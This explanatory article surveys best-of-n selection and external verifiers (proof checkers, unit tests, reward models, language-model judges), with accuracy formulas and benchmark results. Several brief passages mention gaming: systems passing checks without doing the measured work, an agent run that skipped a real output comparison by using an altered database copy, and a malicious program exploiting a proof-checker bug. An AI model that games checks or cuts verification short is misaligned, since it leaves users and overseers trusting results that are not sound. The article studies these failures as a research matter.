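# Best-of-n selection and external verifiers for learned policies: when they improve on the policy alone

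## What a policy, a selector and a verifier are

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better results from a trained model without training it further. The model produces several outputs for the same input, a separate check scores each one, and the system uses the highest-scoring one. Companies often run related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of their chat products, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and researchers apply the same method to software agents and robots. The method rests on the idea that recognising a good output can be easier than producing one. Whether the results justify the extra computation depends on the model, the check, and how the two fail.

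### Policies and candidates

A policy is a model that maps a situation to an output. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which models learn from rewards. A learned policy gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. For each situation, the policy defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, and the system draws one at random, so the same input can give different outputs.

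A language model asked how many positive whole numbers divide 360 writes its solution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A different pick early on can change the rest of the solution, so the model may answer 24, which is correct, on one attempt and 22 on the next. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random choice favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, which should make every attempt identical, although Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the output of commercial services still varies a little. Selection depends on this variation, because choosing among identical answers can't improve the result.

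The second example is a robot arm instructed to put a mug on a plate. Its controller is a vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into a short series of movement commands. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which the policy plans ten steps ahead, the arm carries out the first eight, and the policy then plans again from fresh images. The policy produces a movement by starting from random numbers, called noise, and refining them, so the same images and instruction yield a different movement when the noise changes. One movement might bring the gripper round the mug's handle, and another might close it a centimetre short.

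Each output drawn from the policy is a candidate, and N is the number of candidates. A candidate can be an answer, a program, a movement, or a software agent's entire run, including all its edits and commands. The policy's single-sample accuracy, p, is the chance that a single candidate is correct. Much of the literature calls this pass@1.

"Correct" has an obvious meaning for the divisor problem. A movement is harder to grade because the arm may recover from a poor grasp or drop the mug after a good one. Hsieh and colleagues grade a movement by the chance that the task succeeds if the arm makes that movement now and the unaided policy chooses every later movement.

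### Ways of selecting

A selector is any rule that picks one candidate. The simplest rule, picking at random, serves only as a baseline. Hsieh and colleagues note that a random pick among independently drawn candidates has the same distribution as a single draw. Drawing more candidates therefore helps only if the selector uses some information about which are better.

In best-of-n, a verifier is a check, separate from generation, that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate. *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for robots. At each decision, the policy samples N movements, the verifier scores each one, and the arm executes the movement with the highest score. Best-of-n works the same way in mathematics, except that the system usually chooses once, at the end, whereas the robot chooses again every few steps and each choice changes what it sees next.

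Rejection sampling suits a verifier that only accepts or rejects. The system draws candidates one at a time until the verifier accepts one. With p = 0.3 and a verifier that makes no errors, this takes 1/0.3, or about 3.3, draws on average. A practical system also needs a limit on the number of draws, in case no candidate passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses a version that draws all N candidates and submits a random one of those accepted. Under the same limit, stopping at the first accepted candidate saves draws and is equally likely to submit a correct answer, because the draws are independent and the first accepted candidate is as likely to be correct as a random accepted one.

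The term "rejection sampling" can be confusing because it has three meanings. In statistics, it is a method of sampling from a difficult distribution by drawing from an easier one and keeping each draw with a calculated probability. Lambert uses it for a training recipe in which developers score many outputs and then train the model on the best ones. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that many papers use it to mean best-of-n.

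Majority vote, also called self-consistency, submits the most common answer among the candidates and needs no verifier. Suppose the language model makes ten attempts at the divisor problem. Three give the correct answer, 24. Four give 6, because they factorise 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5 and multiply the exponents without first adding one to each. Three give 22, because they leave out 1 and 360. A majority vote submits 6. A random pick is right three times in ten, and a system with a verifier that can tell right answers from wrong ones submits 24. If the seven wrong answers had all been different, 24 would have won the majority vote with the same three votes.

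Voting also requires that separate answers can be identical, as numerical answers can. Two movements of a robot arm almost never match exactly, so the nearest equivalent for robots is to choose the candidate that lies where the others cluster most densely. Majority vote is better kept separate from verifiers, because it only compares the candidates with one another and uses no outside information, though Iyengar counts it as a kind of verifier.

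### Kinds of verifier

Verifiers differ greatly in how far their approval can be trusted. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, ranks them by two criteria. The first is soundness, or whether a claim that passes the check must be true. The second is resistance to gaming, or whether a system can pass without doing what the check is supposed to measure.

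Their highest-ranked verifier is the proof checker, a program such as Lean that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. To use one on the divisor problem, the model would have to supply a formal statement that 360 has 24 divisors and a proof of it. The checker's core, its kernel, then accepts or rejects the proof. Acceptance establishes the formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) emphasises that this statement may not capture the original question, and the kernel cannot check whether it does. Ding and colleagues write that a kernel "cannot be talked into a false accept", which is slightly too strong. A July release note from Lean (2026) describes a bug, now fixed, through which a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of a falsehood. This risk is small compared with the errors of every other verifier here.

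Unit tests are short programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A pass shows only that the code works on those inputs. A sorting function can pass every test and still crash on an empty list if no test includes one. Tests can also reject a correct program because they check for a detail that the task didn't require. Some mathematical answers can be checked by running code too. For example, a few lines of code could count the divisors of 360 by trying every number from 1 to 360.

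When an output can't be checked by proof or execution, developers often train a reward model, which estimates the output's quality as a numerical score. An outcome reward model scores the finished answer. A process reward model scores each step, so it could mark down the line where the exponents went wrong even if the final number looked plausible. Ding and colleagues rank reward models below tests because a reward model is itself a trained model. Its reliability has to be judged from its track record, and it can fail without warning on outputs unlike those in its training data. Scoring each step does not by itself raise a verifier's rank, because a model's score for a step is still an estimate. A step counts as tested when a program executes it.

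A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that is given the question and a candidate and asked whether the candidate is right or how good it is. It needs no special training and can assess an essay or a research plan for which no test exists. Ding and colleagues rank this kind of check lowest, below human experts. They cite biases towards answers in a certain position, longer answers, and the judge's own writing. The ranking is less firm near the bottom than at the top, though, and a strong judge may well beat a reward model trained on narrow material.

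For robot movements, the usual counterpart is a learned value function, which predicts from the current images and a proposed movement how likely the task is to succeed. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), a study of planning for robots, gives the example of V-GPS, which reorders candidate actions by such a prediction. Hsieh and colleagues train their value function on recordings of the policy's own runs, labelled only with final success or failure. A value function belongs with the learned verifiers on the ranking, and its job is arguably the hardest among them because it has to forecast the consequences of a movement the arm has not yet made, whereas a reward model evaluates an answer that already exists. Some robot systems instead use a vision-language model as a judge, which Park and colleagues consider too slow for real-time control. Others rank movements by the policy's own confidence,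 which involves no outside check.

Some of these verifiers return a verdict and others return a score. A threshold converts a score into a verdict, for example by accepting every candidate that scores above 0.8. Two numbers then describe the verifier's behaviour. Its true acceptance rate is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates it accepts. A perfect verifier would have a true acceptance rate of 100% and a false acceptance rate of 0%.

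### The two factors of success

A selector that only chooses among candidates cannot submit an answer that the policy never produced. The chance of submitting a correct answer therefore splits into two factors, which Iyengar writes as follows:

success = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is selected, given that it exists)

The first factor is coverage, also called pass@N or oracle accuracy, which depends on the policy and on N. The second also depends on the selector and on how many wrong candidates there are alongside the right ones. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the two as separate resources, because repeated sampling makes a good candidate more likely to appear but doesn't help a system recognise it. *Beyond Visual Quality* makes the same distinction for robots, between whether a set of movements contains a successful one and whether the selection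 rule finds it.

Coverage follows from p by a short calculation. One candidate is wrong with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.3 and N = 10, the probability that at least one attempt is correct is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. A perfect verifier would raise the success rate to that level, while picking an attempt at random would leave it at 30%, for the reason shown in the table.

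| N | Coverage | Chance that a random pick is correct, given that a correct candidate exists | Success of a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 100% | 30% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 58.8% | 30% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 36.1% | 30% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 30.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 30.0% | 30% |

As coverage rises, the second factor falls by exactly enough to cancel the gain. Selecting from ten candidates improves on the policy alone only if the selector finds a correct one in more than 30.9% of the cases where one exists. If it did so in 60% of those cases, the system would succeed 58% of the time, nearly double the policy's own rate. At 20%, the system would succeed 19% of the time, which is worse than taking the first output. A selector can do that badly if it systematically prefers a certain kind of mistake, as the majority vote did in the divisor example.

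The same sum can be taken over the number of correct candidates. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) multiplies the probability of having k correct candidates among N by the selector's chance of success at that k, then adds the results over all k. For a random pick, the chance of success is k/N and the sum is p. For a perfect verifier, it is 1 whenever k is at least 1, and the sum is coverage. Any other selector has its own chance of success at each k.

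The coverage formula also gives the number of draws needed to reach a target coverage. At p = 0.3, nine draws bring coverage above 95%. At p = 0.01, the same target takes 299 draws, and at p = 0 no number of draws is enough.

All these figures assume independent draws on equally hard problems. Real problems vary in difficulty, so putting an average p into the formula overestimates coverage. In an example from *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), a policy that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half has a coverage of 1/2 at two draws, but the formula gives 3/4.

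Researchers and engineers disagree on what to do about the gap between p and coverage. Some would add a verifier, because correct answers are often already among the samples and a check can find them. Others warn that the verifier's errors limit the gain and that a longer search may turn up more convincing mistakes. A third approach is to choose the answer that the samples agree on most, which needs no verifier and works as long as correct answers match more often than wrong ones. A fourth is to improve the policy itself so that its first output is good enough to use.

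## The case for adding a verifier

A policy that fails a task on its first attempt often succeeds on a later one. People who favour adding a verifier conclude that the policy already has much of the ability they want and lacks only a way to tell its good outputs from its bad ones. They expect a verifier to be easier to build than a better policy, because checking an answer usually takes less skill than finding it. Few people can factorise a ten-digit number by hand, but anyone who can multiply can check a proposed pair of factors.

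On many tasks, researchers have found that repeated attempts often include a correct one. How much easier checking is than solving varies more from task to task. A proof checker can verify a proof mechanically, whereas checking a software agent's run may require finding the one decisive mistake among hundreds of commands.

### A small model with a verifier against a large one

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) made the case in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, in a form that later work still follows. At OpenAI they collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that each take two to eight steps to solve. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) solved only about a fifth of the test problems after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. Extrapolating from the model sizes they tried, they estimated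 that fine-tuning alone would need a model with 10^16 parameters to reach 80%. That is more than 50,000 times the size of the largest GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write solutions, drew 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. On the test problems they used best-of-n with 100 solutions each, selecting the one the verifier rated highest. With the verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered each problem once. They equate the gain to a thirtyfold increase in model size.

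Although the models are smaller, this method takes more computation to run. The computation needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so writing and scoring 100 solutions with the small models takes about seven times as much computation as writing one solution with the large model. However, the developer does not have to train the large model.

The verifier did not help when the training set was small. Cobbe and colleagues believe it overfitted to the correct answers before it had learned what sound reasoning looks like. A large generator paired with a small verifier did much better than a small generator paired with a large verifier, which fits the idea that recognizing a correct solution is easier than writing one. However, they suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues and did not follow the reasoning closely. Longer fine-tuning kept improving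 the generator's single-answer accuracy but reduced its coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts, because its attempts became too alike. The researchers therefore stopped fine-tuning it after two passes through the data.

Accuracy rose as the system drew more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall, an early example of overoptimisation, to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which a larger search is more likely to find. They used 100 solutions per problem for most of their tests because that gave most of the benefit, and found that a vote among the three to five highest-scoring solutions raised accuracy further.

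### How coverage grows with the number of attempts

Cobbe and colleagues drew hundreds of solutions per problem, while Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 and measured how coverage grew. The five tasks were two sets of mathematics problems with numerical answers, a set of formal proofs, competitive programming, and SWE-bench Lite, in which an agent must fix real faults reported in open-source software.

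Coverage rose on every task, and some of the weakest models gained the most. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of the competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The 57% probably overstates the model's ability, because MATH grades only the final answer and 10,000 attempts allow for many lucky guesses. But when Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions by a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that had reached the expected answer on GSM8K, they found sound reasoning in more than 90%, even on problems the model rarely solved. A verifier that could follow the reasoning would therefore have had sound solutions to select. Repeated attempts did not help the Pythia models with programming, where none of them solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts.

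On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per bug, at least one attempt succeeded for 56% of the bugs, a measure called coverage. The best published system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. Brown and colleagues identified the successful attempts with the same tests that grade the benchmark. A developer facing a new bug would have to write comparable tests first, or choose among the attempts with a less reliable check.

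Brown and colleagues found that on most tasks coverage c follows a simple curve in the number of attempts k:

c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Both are negative when coverage rises towards 100%, so each further gain takes many more attempts than the last. As a rough illustration, a curve through the two SWE-bench Lite figures, 15.9% at one attempt and 56% at 250, has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts 27% at five attempts, where Brown and colleagues measured 29.6%. The formula for equally hard problems would have predicted 58%. If the curve held beyond 250 attempts, 80% coverage would take more than 20,000. The fit is less close than for the laws that relate a model's performance to its training, and it is poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs.

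Even a few attempts by a cheaper model could solve more problems for less money than one attempt by a more expensive model. At 2024 prices, running the DeepSeek model five times on every SWE-bench Lite issue cost $10.80 in total, and at least one attempt succeeded on 29.6% of the issues. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet once on each issue cost $51 and fixed 26.7%. These figures leave out the cost of a verifier good enough to find the successful attempt.

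For the problems with numerical answers, Brown and colleagues had no such check, so they tried selecting answers by majority vote and with a reward model. As the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH rose from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the best selection method's accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The 57-point gap at 10,000 attempts is an upper limit on what a better verifier could add, though advocates of verifiers treat it as a measure of that gain. Part of the gap may come from lucky guesses that a good verifier ought to reject.

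The models in these experiments are now far behind the leading ones, but repeated attempts also raise coverage for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Three more attempts eliminated 93% of Astra's single-attempt failures but only 29% of Sol's. A perfect verifier choosing among four attempts would therefore raise either model's score by roughly 11 to 13 points. The gain is limited for Astra because it has few failures left to correct, and for Sol because it failed most of its missed tasks on all four attempts.

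### A theorem about verification and imitation

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman et al., 2025) gives a mathematical argument for verification that does not assume checking is easier than solving. The paper compares two ways of training a model to use a budget of H tokens well. An imitating method receives n correct solutions from an expert and learns to write similar ones. A verifier-based method instead receives n of the model's own attempts, each with a reward for how well it did.

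The reward is 0 for every token until the attempt reaches a correct solution and 1 for every token after that. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, an attempt that reaches a correct solution at token 400 receives a total reward of about 600, and one that never reaches a correct solution receives 0. A model can therefore raise its total reward by solving more problems or by solving them sooner.

The result requires the starting model to have two properties. The first is heterogeneity, which means that its attempts at the same problem vary widely in reward, for instance because some correct solutions are direct and others take detours. The second is what Setlur and colleagues call anti-concentration, which means that on every problem, at least a fixed share of the model's attempts beat its own average reward by a set margin. The margin is larger when rewards vary more and when the expert is allowed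 to differ more from the starting model.

Under these conditions, any imitation method can fall short of the expert by order H/√n, while a simple verifier-based method falls short of the best expert by at most order H/n. If the training data grows in proportion to the token budget, the gap between them grows as √H. If H and n are both 10,000, then ignoring constant factors, the shortfall is 100 for imitation and 1 for the verifier-based method.

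An imitator is trained on correct solutions of very different lengths, with nothing to mark the better ones, so it uses its data to learn to reproduce the whole mixture. But a learner with rewards only needs to find which of the model's own attempts did well and make those more likely. If good attempts are reasonably common, as anti-concentration requires, a modest number of labelled samples will be enough to find them.

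The bound on imitation describes a worst case. Every imitating algorithm does this badly for some expert and some reward, but a particular model trained by imitation may do much better. "Verifier-based" methods also include reinforcement learning, in which the verifier is used to train the policy and need not run afterwards. The method in the proof works this way. It trains verifiers on the labelled attempts, then trains the policy to do well even by the least favourable verifier that fits the data. The theorem therefore supports using a verifier to improve the policy as much as it supports best-of-n.

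Setlur and colleagues compared best-of-n, using a trained verifier, with an imitation method on problems from MATH, using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. For the imitation method, they built training examples by joining a random number of the model's wrong solutions to a correct one, so that the model would learn to keep revising until it succeeded. Best-of-n was about eight times as efficient with inference tokens and more than six times as efficient with training data. In the 3-billion-parameter model, its lead widened as they increased data and tokens together, in line with the theorem.

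They also divided the problems by heterogeneity, or how much the model's attempts varied. Best-of-n led by 4.7 percentage points where attempts varied most and by 2.6 in the middle group, but imitation led by 2.1 points where they varied least. This supports the theory more strongly than the overall lead does, because the theory predicts that the advantage depends on variation. Best-of-n won on average because most problems fell towards the more varied end, so a policy with less varied outputs could reverse the result.

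### Building a finer verifier from a language model

Neither the theorem nor the growth of coverage provides a verifier for tasks that lack a reliable automatic check. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (July 2026), Kwok, Li and colleagues use an existing language model as the verifier, without training it. They start from the problem that ordinary language-model judges give many candidates the same grade. On Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark in which agents carry out long tasks by typing commands, 26.7% of a judge's comparisons between runs ended in ties.

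Before a model writes a grade, it assigns a probability to every possible grade, and an ordinary judge reports only the most likely one. Kwok and colleagues' first change is to report the average grade, weighted by probability. Suppose that on a scale of 1 to 5, a judge gives one run a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another run a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4. An ordinary judge gives both runs a 5, while the weighted averages are 4.6 and 4.9. They also use 20 grades instead of 5.

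In one example, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the successful run, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs directly. In the failed run, it stopped waiting and made the comparison on an altered copy of the database. An ordinary judge using a 5-grade scale ranked the successful run higher in 12 of 100 comparisons and tied the two runs in the other 88. Breaking the ties at random would have brought the 12 up to about 56. The weighted average ranked the successful run higher 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on a 20-grade scale. But it also ranked the failed run higher 31 times on the 5-grade scale and 23 times on the 20-grade scale, an error the ordinary judge never made.

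The second change is to repeat each evaluation and average the results. This reduces random variation between readings but can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. The third is to replace one broad question about correctness with three narrower ones: whether the run met every requirement of the task, whether its final output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure. Putting the three changes together, the score of a run τ on a task x is

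R(x, τ) = (1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) φ(v_g)

where C is the number of criteria, K the number of repetitions, p the model's probability for grade v_g, and φ(v_g) the grade's numerical value. The innermost sum is the weighted average from the example, and the outer sums average it over repetitions and criteria.

Kwok and colleagues tested each change by showing the verifier pairs of runs of the same task, one successful and one failed. Finer grades raised the share of pairs it ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%, and sixteen repetitions raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Using a single criterion gave 75.2% to 76.4%, and using all three together gave 78.3%. These gains are useful, but the verifier still ranks the failed run higher in more than a fifth of pairs.

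### Choosing among many candidates

The verifier reads two runs at a time, so picking the best of N takes a tournament. The system rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and converts the difference between two runs into a probability that run i is better than run j:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_i − R_j)))

Each run collects these probabilities as fractional wins. Comparing every pair of N candidates takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 190 when N is 20. Kwok and colleagues reduce this number in three steps.

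1. They arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each one with its two neighbours, which takes N comparisons. Every candidate appears once in the first position of the prompt and once in the second, so a bias towards either position tends to cancel.
2. They take the k candidates with the best average result as "pivots".
3. They compare every other candidate with every pivot, and the pivots with one another. The candidate with the highest average over all its comparisons wins.

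The total is N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 20 + 51 + 3 = 74 with 20 candidates and 3 pivots. The published algorithm skips pairs already compared in the ring, which removes four to six comparisons. At the default settings of three criteria and eight repetitions, each comparison takes 24 readings by the verifier, so the shortened tournament needs well over 1,000 readings per task.

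Kwok and colleagues measured the trade-off with 20 runs per task on Terminal-Bench V2, using an agent program called Terminus-2.

| Selection | Comparisons across the benchmark | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single run, no selection | none | 52.64% |
| 1 pivot | 2,570 | 65.83% |
| 3 pivots | 4,723 | 66.17% |
| 9 pivots | 9,630 | 67.13% |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.42% |

Selection adds almost 15 points here, and using a single pivot gives 13 of them with a fifth of the compute needed to compare every pair.

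### What the verifier recovered

The headline result comes from a stronger agent with less room to improve. GPT-5.5, running in an agent program called Capy, solved 83.1% of Terminal-Bench V2 with one run per task. Kwok and colleagues drew five runs per task, for a coverage of 92.1%, and their verifier's choices solved 86.5%, a gain of 3.4 of the 9.0 points available, or 38%. On tasks with at least one successful run, the verifier chose a successful one 93.9% of the time, compared with 90.2% for a random pick. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the gain amounts to about three tasks, and chance could account for a good part of it.

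Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged the runs, is an older and cheaper model than GPT-5.5, so it could hardly have helped if judging these runs took as much skill as producing them. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that recognizing a good run is easier than producing one, although a gain of three tasks is weak evidence on its own.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults, the candidates were one run each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Their average was 76.1% and their coverage was 84.4%. The verifier reached 78.2%, which closes a quarter of the gap between the average and coverage. The average is a low baseline, however, because a developer with access to all three models could use the best one. Claude Opus 4.5 alone solved 76.8%, so the verifier added 1.4 points, or about seven faults, and required two more runs and the comparisons.

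Gains were larger in mathematics, where selection raised a base model's score from 71.5% to 90.0% on problems from AIME, an American high-school competition, and from 52.0% to 73.3% on the harder HMMT. Kwok and colleagues also report that the method ranks videos of robot runs more accurately than several reward models built for robots.

The method needs the verifier's probabilities for each grade, which the public interfaces to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 don't provide. As a workaround, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of both runs and passed it to Gemini 2.5 Flash for scoring. With one evaluation per pair, this ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number grades.

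### Parallel attempts in commercial products

The leading laboratories sell modes that work on a problem along several lines at once, but they publish little about how these modes arrive at one answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses parallel computation at inference. OpenAI treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as a good guide to Pro, but it tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could change the risks. This precaution is reasonable because a system that makes many attempts may succeed at dangerous tasks where a single attempt would usually fail. OpenAI also offers GPT-6 Astra Pro on its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, but its announcement of the model does not explain how the Pro version works.

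Google's counterpart is Deep Think. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, attributes its results to exploring several hypotheses in parallel. The 2026 version runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored 84.6% in February on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 31.1%, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*. The two systems run on different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of parallel reasoning.

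It is unclear from these accounts whether the product picks one attempt with a verifier, takes a vote, or merges several attempts into a new answer. They show that the companies consider parallel attempts worth selling at a higher price, which is weaker support for verifiers than a measured gain would be. The compute used is just as hard to establish. An OpenAI paper from July 2026 listed results for three GPT-5.6 Pro models, but The Decoder's *OpenAI paper reveals three GPT-5.6 Pro models* notes that it gave average token counts only for the standard models.

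## The case that verifier errors set a ceiling

If a verifier accepts some wrong answers, a wrong one may pass before a correct one does. Allowing more draws does not help in that case, because the search ends when a candidate passes.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *Inference Scaling fLaws* that when a verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, accuracy has an upper limit that more computation cannot raise. They add that when wrong answers do harm, the best number of candidates is often small and sometimes zero. A revised version appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2026). The models tested are long out of date, so the measurements are now mainly of historical interest, but the argument still applies to any policy whose verifier makes such errors.

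### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises with a few unit tests per exercise. Extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as correct only if it also passed the extended ones. Each model wrote at least 50 programs per exercise.

In one exercise, a function has to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program by CodeGen-6B, a small model, picked out the positive numbers but also converted them to integers, so 2.5 would have become 2. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Other wrong programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

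Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when weaker models wrote them. (Iyengar confirms that stronger models' wrong programs are more likely to pass, but stronger models write fewer wrong programs.) For many of the weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt. Drawing programs from such a model until one passes can therefore never match that accuracy, however many are drawn.

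A small model with a verifier can still beat a much larger one, as Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model did because its verifier was good enough on those problems. Most of the effect in the programming experiment came from exercises with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of 321 MBPP exercises, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. The experiment also understated the verifier's errors, because Stroebl and colleagues left out exercises on which the original tests rejected programs that the extended tests accepted. Their verifier therefore never rejected a correct program.

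### The formula for accept-or-reject verification

Iyengar gives an exact formula for a verifier that accepts or rejects each candidate. Let t be its true acceptance rate and f its false acceptance rate on a given problem, and let p be the policy's single-sample accuracy there. For each draw,

a = tp is the chance that the candidate is correct and accepted

s = tp + f(1 − p) is the chance that the verifier accepts it, right or wrong

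The system reaches draw k only if the verifier has rejected all the earlier candidates, which happens with probability (1 − s)^(k−1). Draw k then produces an accepted, correct answer with probability a. Adding these chances over N draws gives the probability of submitting a correct answer:

S_N = a + a(1 − s) + … + a(1 − s)^(N−1) = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

The factor in brackets is the chance that at least one candidate passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/s, the precision ceiling, is the chance that a candidate that passed is correct. With no limit on draws, the system needs 1/s draws on average and its accuracy equals the ceiling, as *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also shows.

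Suppose p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2. Then a = 0.27, s = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41, and the ceiling is 0.27/0.41, or 66%.

| N | Coverage | Correct answer submitted | The same, if the system submits its last candidate when none passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 27.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 42.9% | 44.7% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 57.9% | 58.5% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 64.9% | 65.0% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 65.8% | 65.8% |

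After sixteen draws, the candidates almost certainly include a correct one, but the system still submits a wrong one about a third of the time. A different model that answers this problem correctly 70% of the time would do better with one attempt than this system could with any number of draws.

### When the ceiling is above the policy's own accuracy

A verifier is useful here only if the ceiling exceeds p. Subtracting one from the other gives

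a/s − p = p(1 − p)(t − f)/s

For any p between 0 and 1, this is positive exactly when t is greater than f. The verifier has to accept correct candidates at a higher rate than wrong ones, and being strict or lenient with both does not help. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) derives the same dependence on t − f, which statisticians call Youden's index.

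The result is easier to remember in terms of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, shows that acceptance by a verifier multiplies the odds by t/f:

odds after acceptance = (t/f) × p/(1 − p)

In the example, the odds start at 3 to 7 and t/f is 4.5, so they become 13.5 to 7, which is again 66%. If t equals f, the odds do not change. If t is smaller than f, the odds fall, but Aksu points out that reversing the verifier's verdicts would make it informative.

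Language-model judges can have a much lower ratio than 4.5. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On average they accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.84. On a problem with p = 0.3, a verifier with those rates would have a ceiling of 44%.

### When no candidate passes

At N = 1, the system in the example does worse than the policy alone (27% against 30%) because the verifier cannot improve the single candidate. It rejects one correct candidate in ten, and the system then submits nothing. The loss can be larger in practice. When Iyengar applied a fixed acceptance threshold to single runs of a software agent, the share of faults fixed fell from 32.5% to 25.1%.

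A fallback answer removes this loss. The procedure that Mukherjee and colleagues analyse for a fixed batch of candidates returns one of them even when the verifier has accepted none. If the fallback is the last candidate, success becomes

S_N + (1 − t)p(1 − s)^(N−1)

The added term is the chance that the verifier rejects every candidate even though the last one is correct. If the system reaches the last candidate, it submits it whatever the verdict, so the final check is always unnecessary and the formula gives exactly p at N = 1. The fallback adds 1.8 percentage points at two draws and almost nothing by eight, and it does not change the ceiling.

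Whether to use a fallback depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the example, a rejected candidate is correct only about 5% of the time. Submitting one makes sense in an exam with no penalty for guessing, but a developer would probably prefer to be told that no program passed.

### Why hard problems suffer most

Now suppose that p is 0.02 and the verifier is unchanged. Each draw has a 0.018 probability of producing a correct candidate that passes and a 0.196 probability of producing a wrong one that passes. The ceiling is 0.018/0.214, or 8.4%. With 100 draws, coverage is 87%, but about eleven in twelve submitted answers are wrong.

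The verifier still multiplies the odds by 4.5, and 8.4% is about four times the policy's accuracy, a larger proportional gain than on the easier problem. But wrong candidates outnumber correct ones by 49 to 1, so with a false acceptance rate of 20%, the verifier accepts far more wrong answers than right ones. A ceiling of 90% would require a false acceptance rate of 4.3% at p = 0.3 and only 0.2% at p = 0.02. This weakens the case for repeated sampling on problems the policy rarely solves, which is where coverage makes it look most promising.

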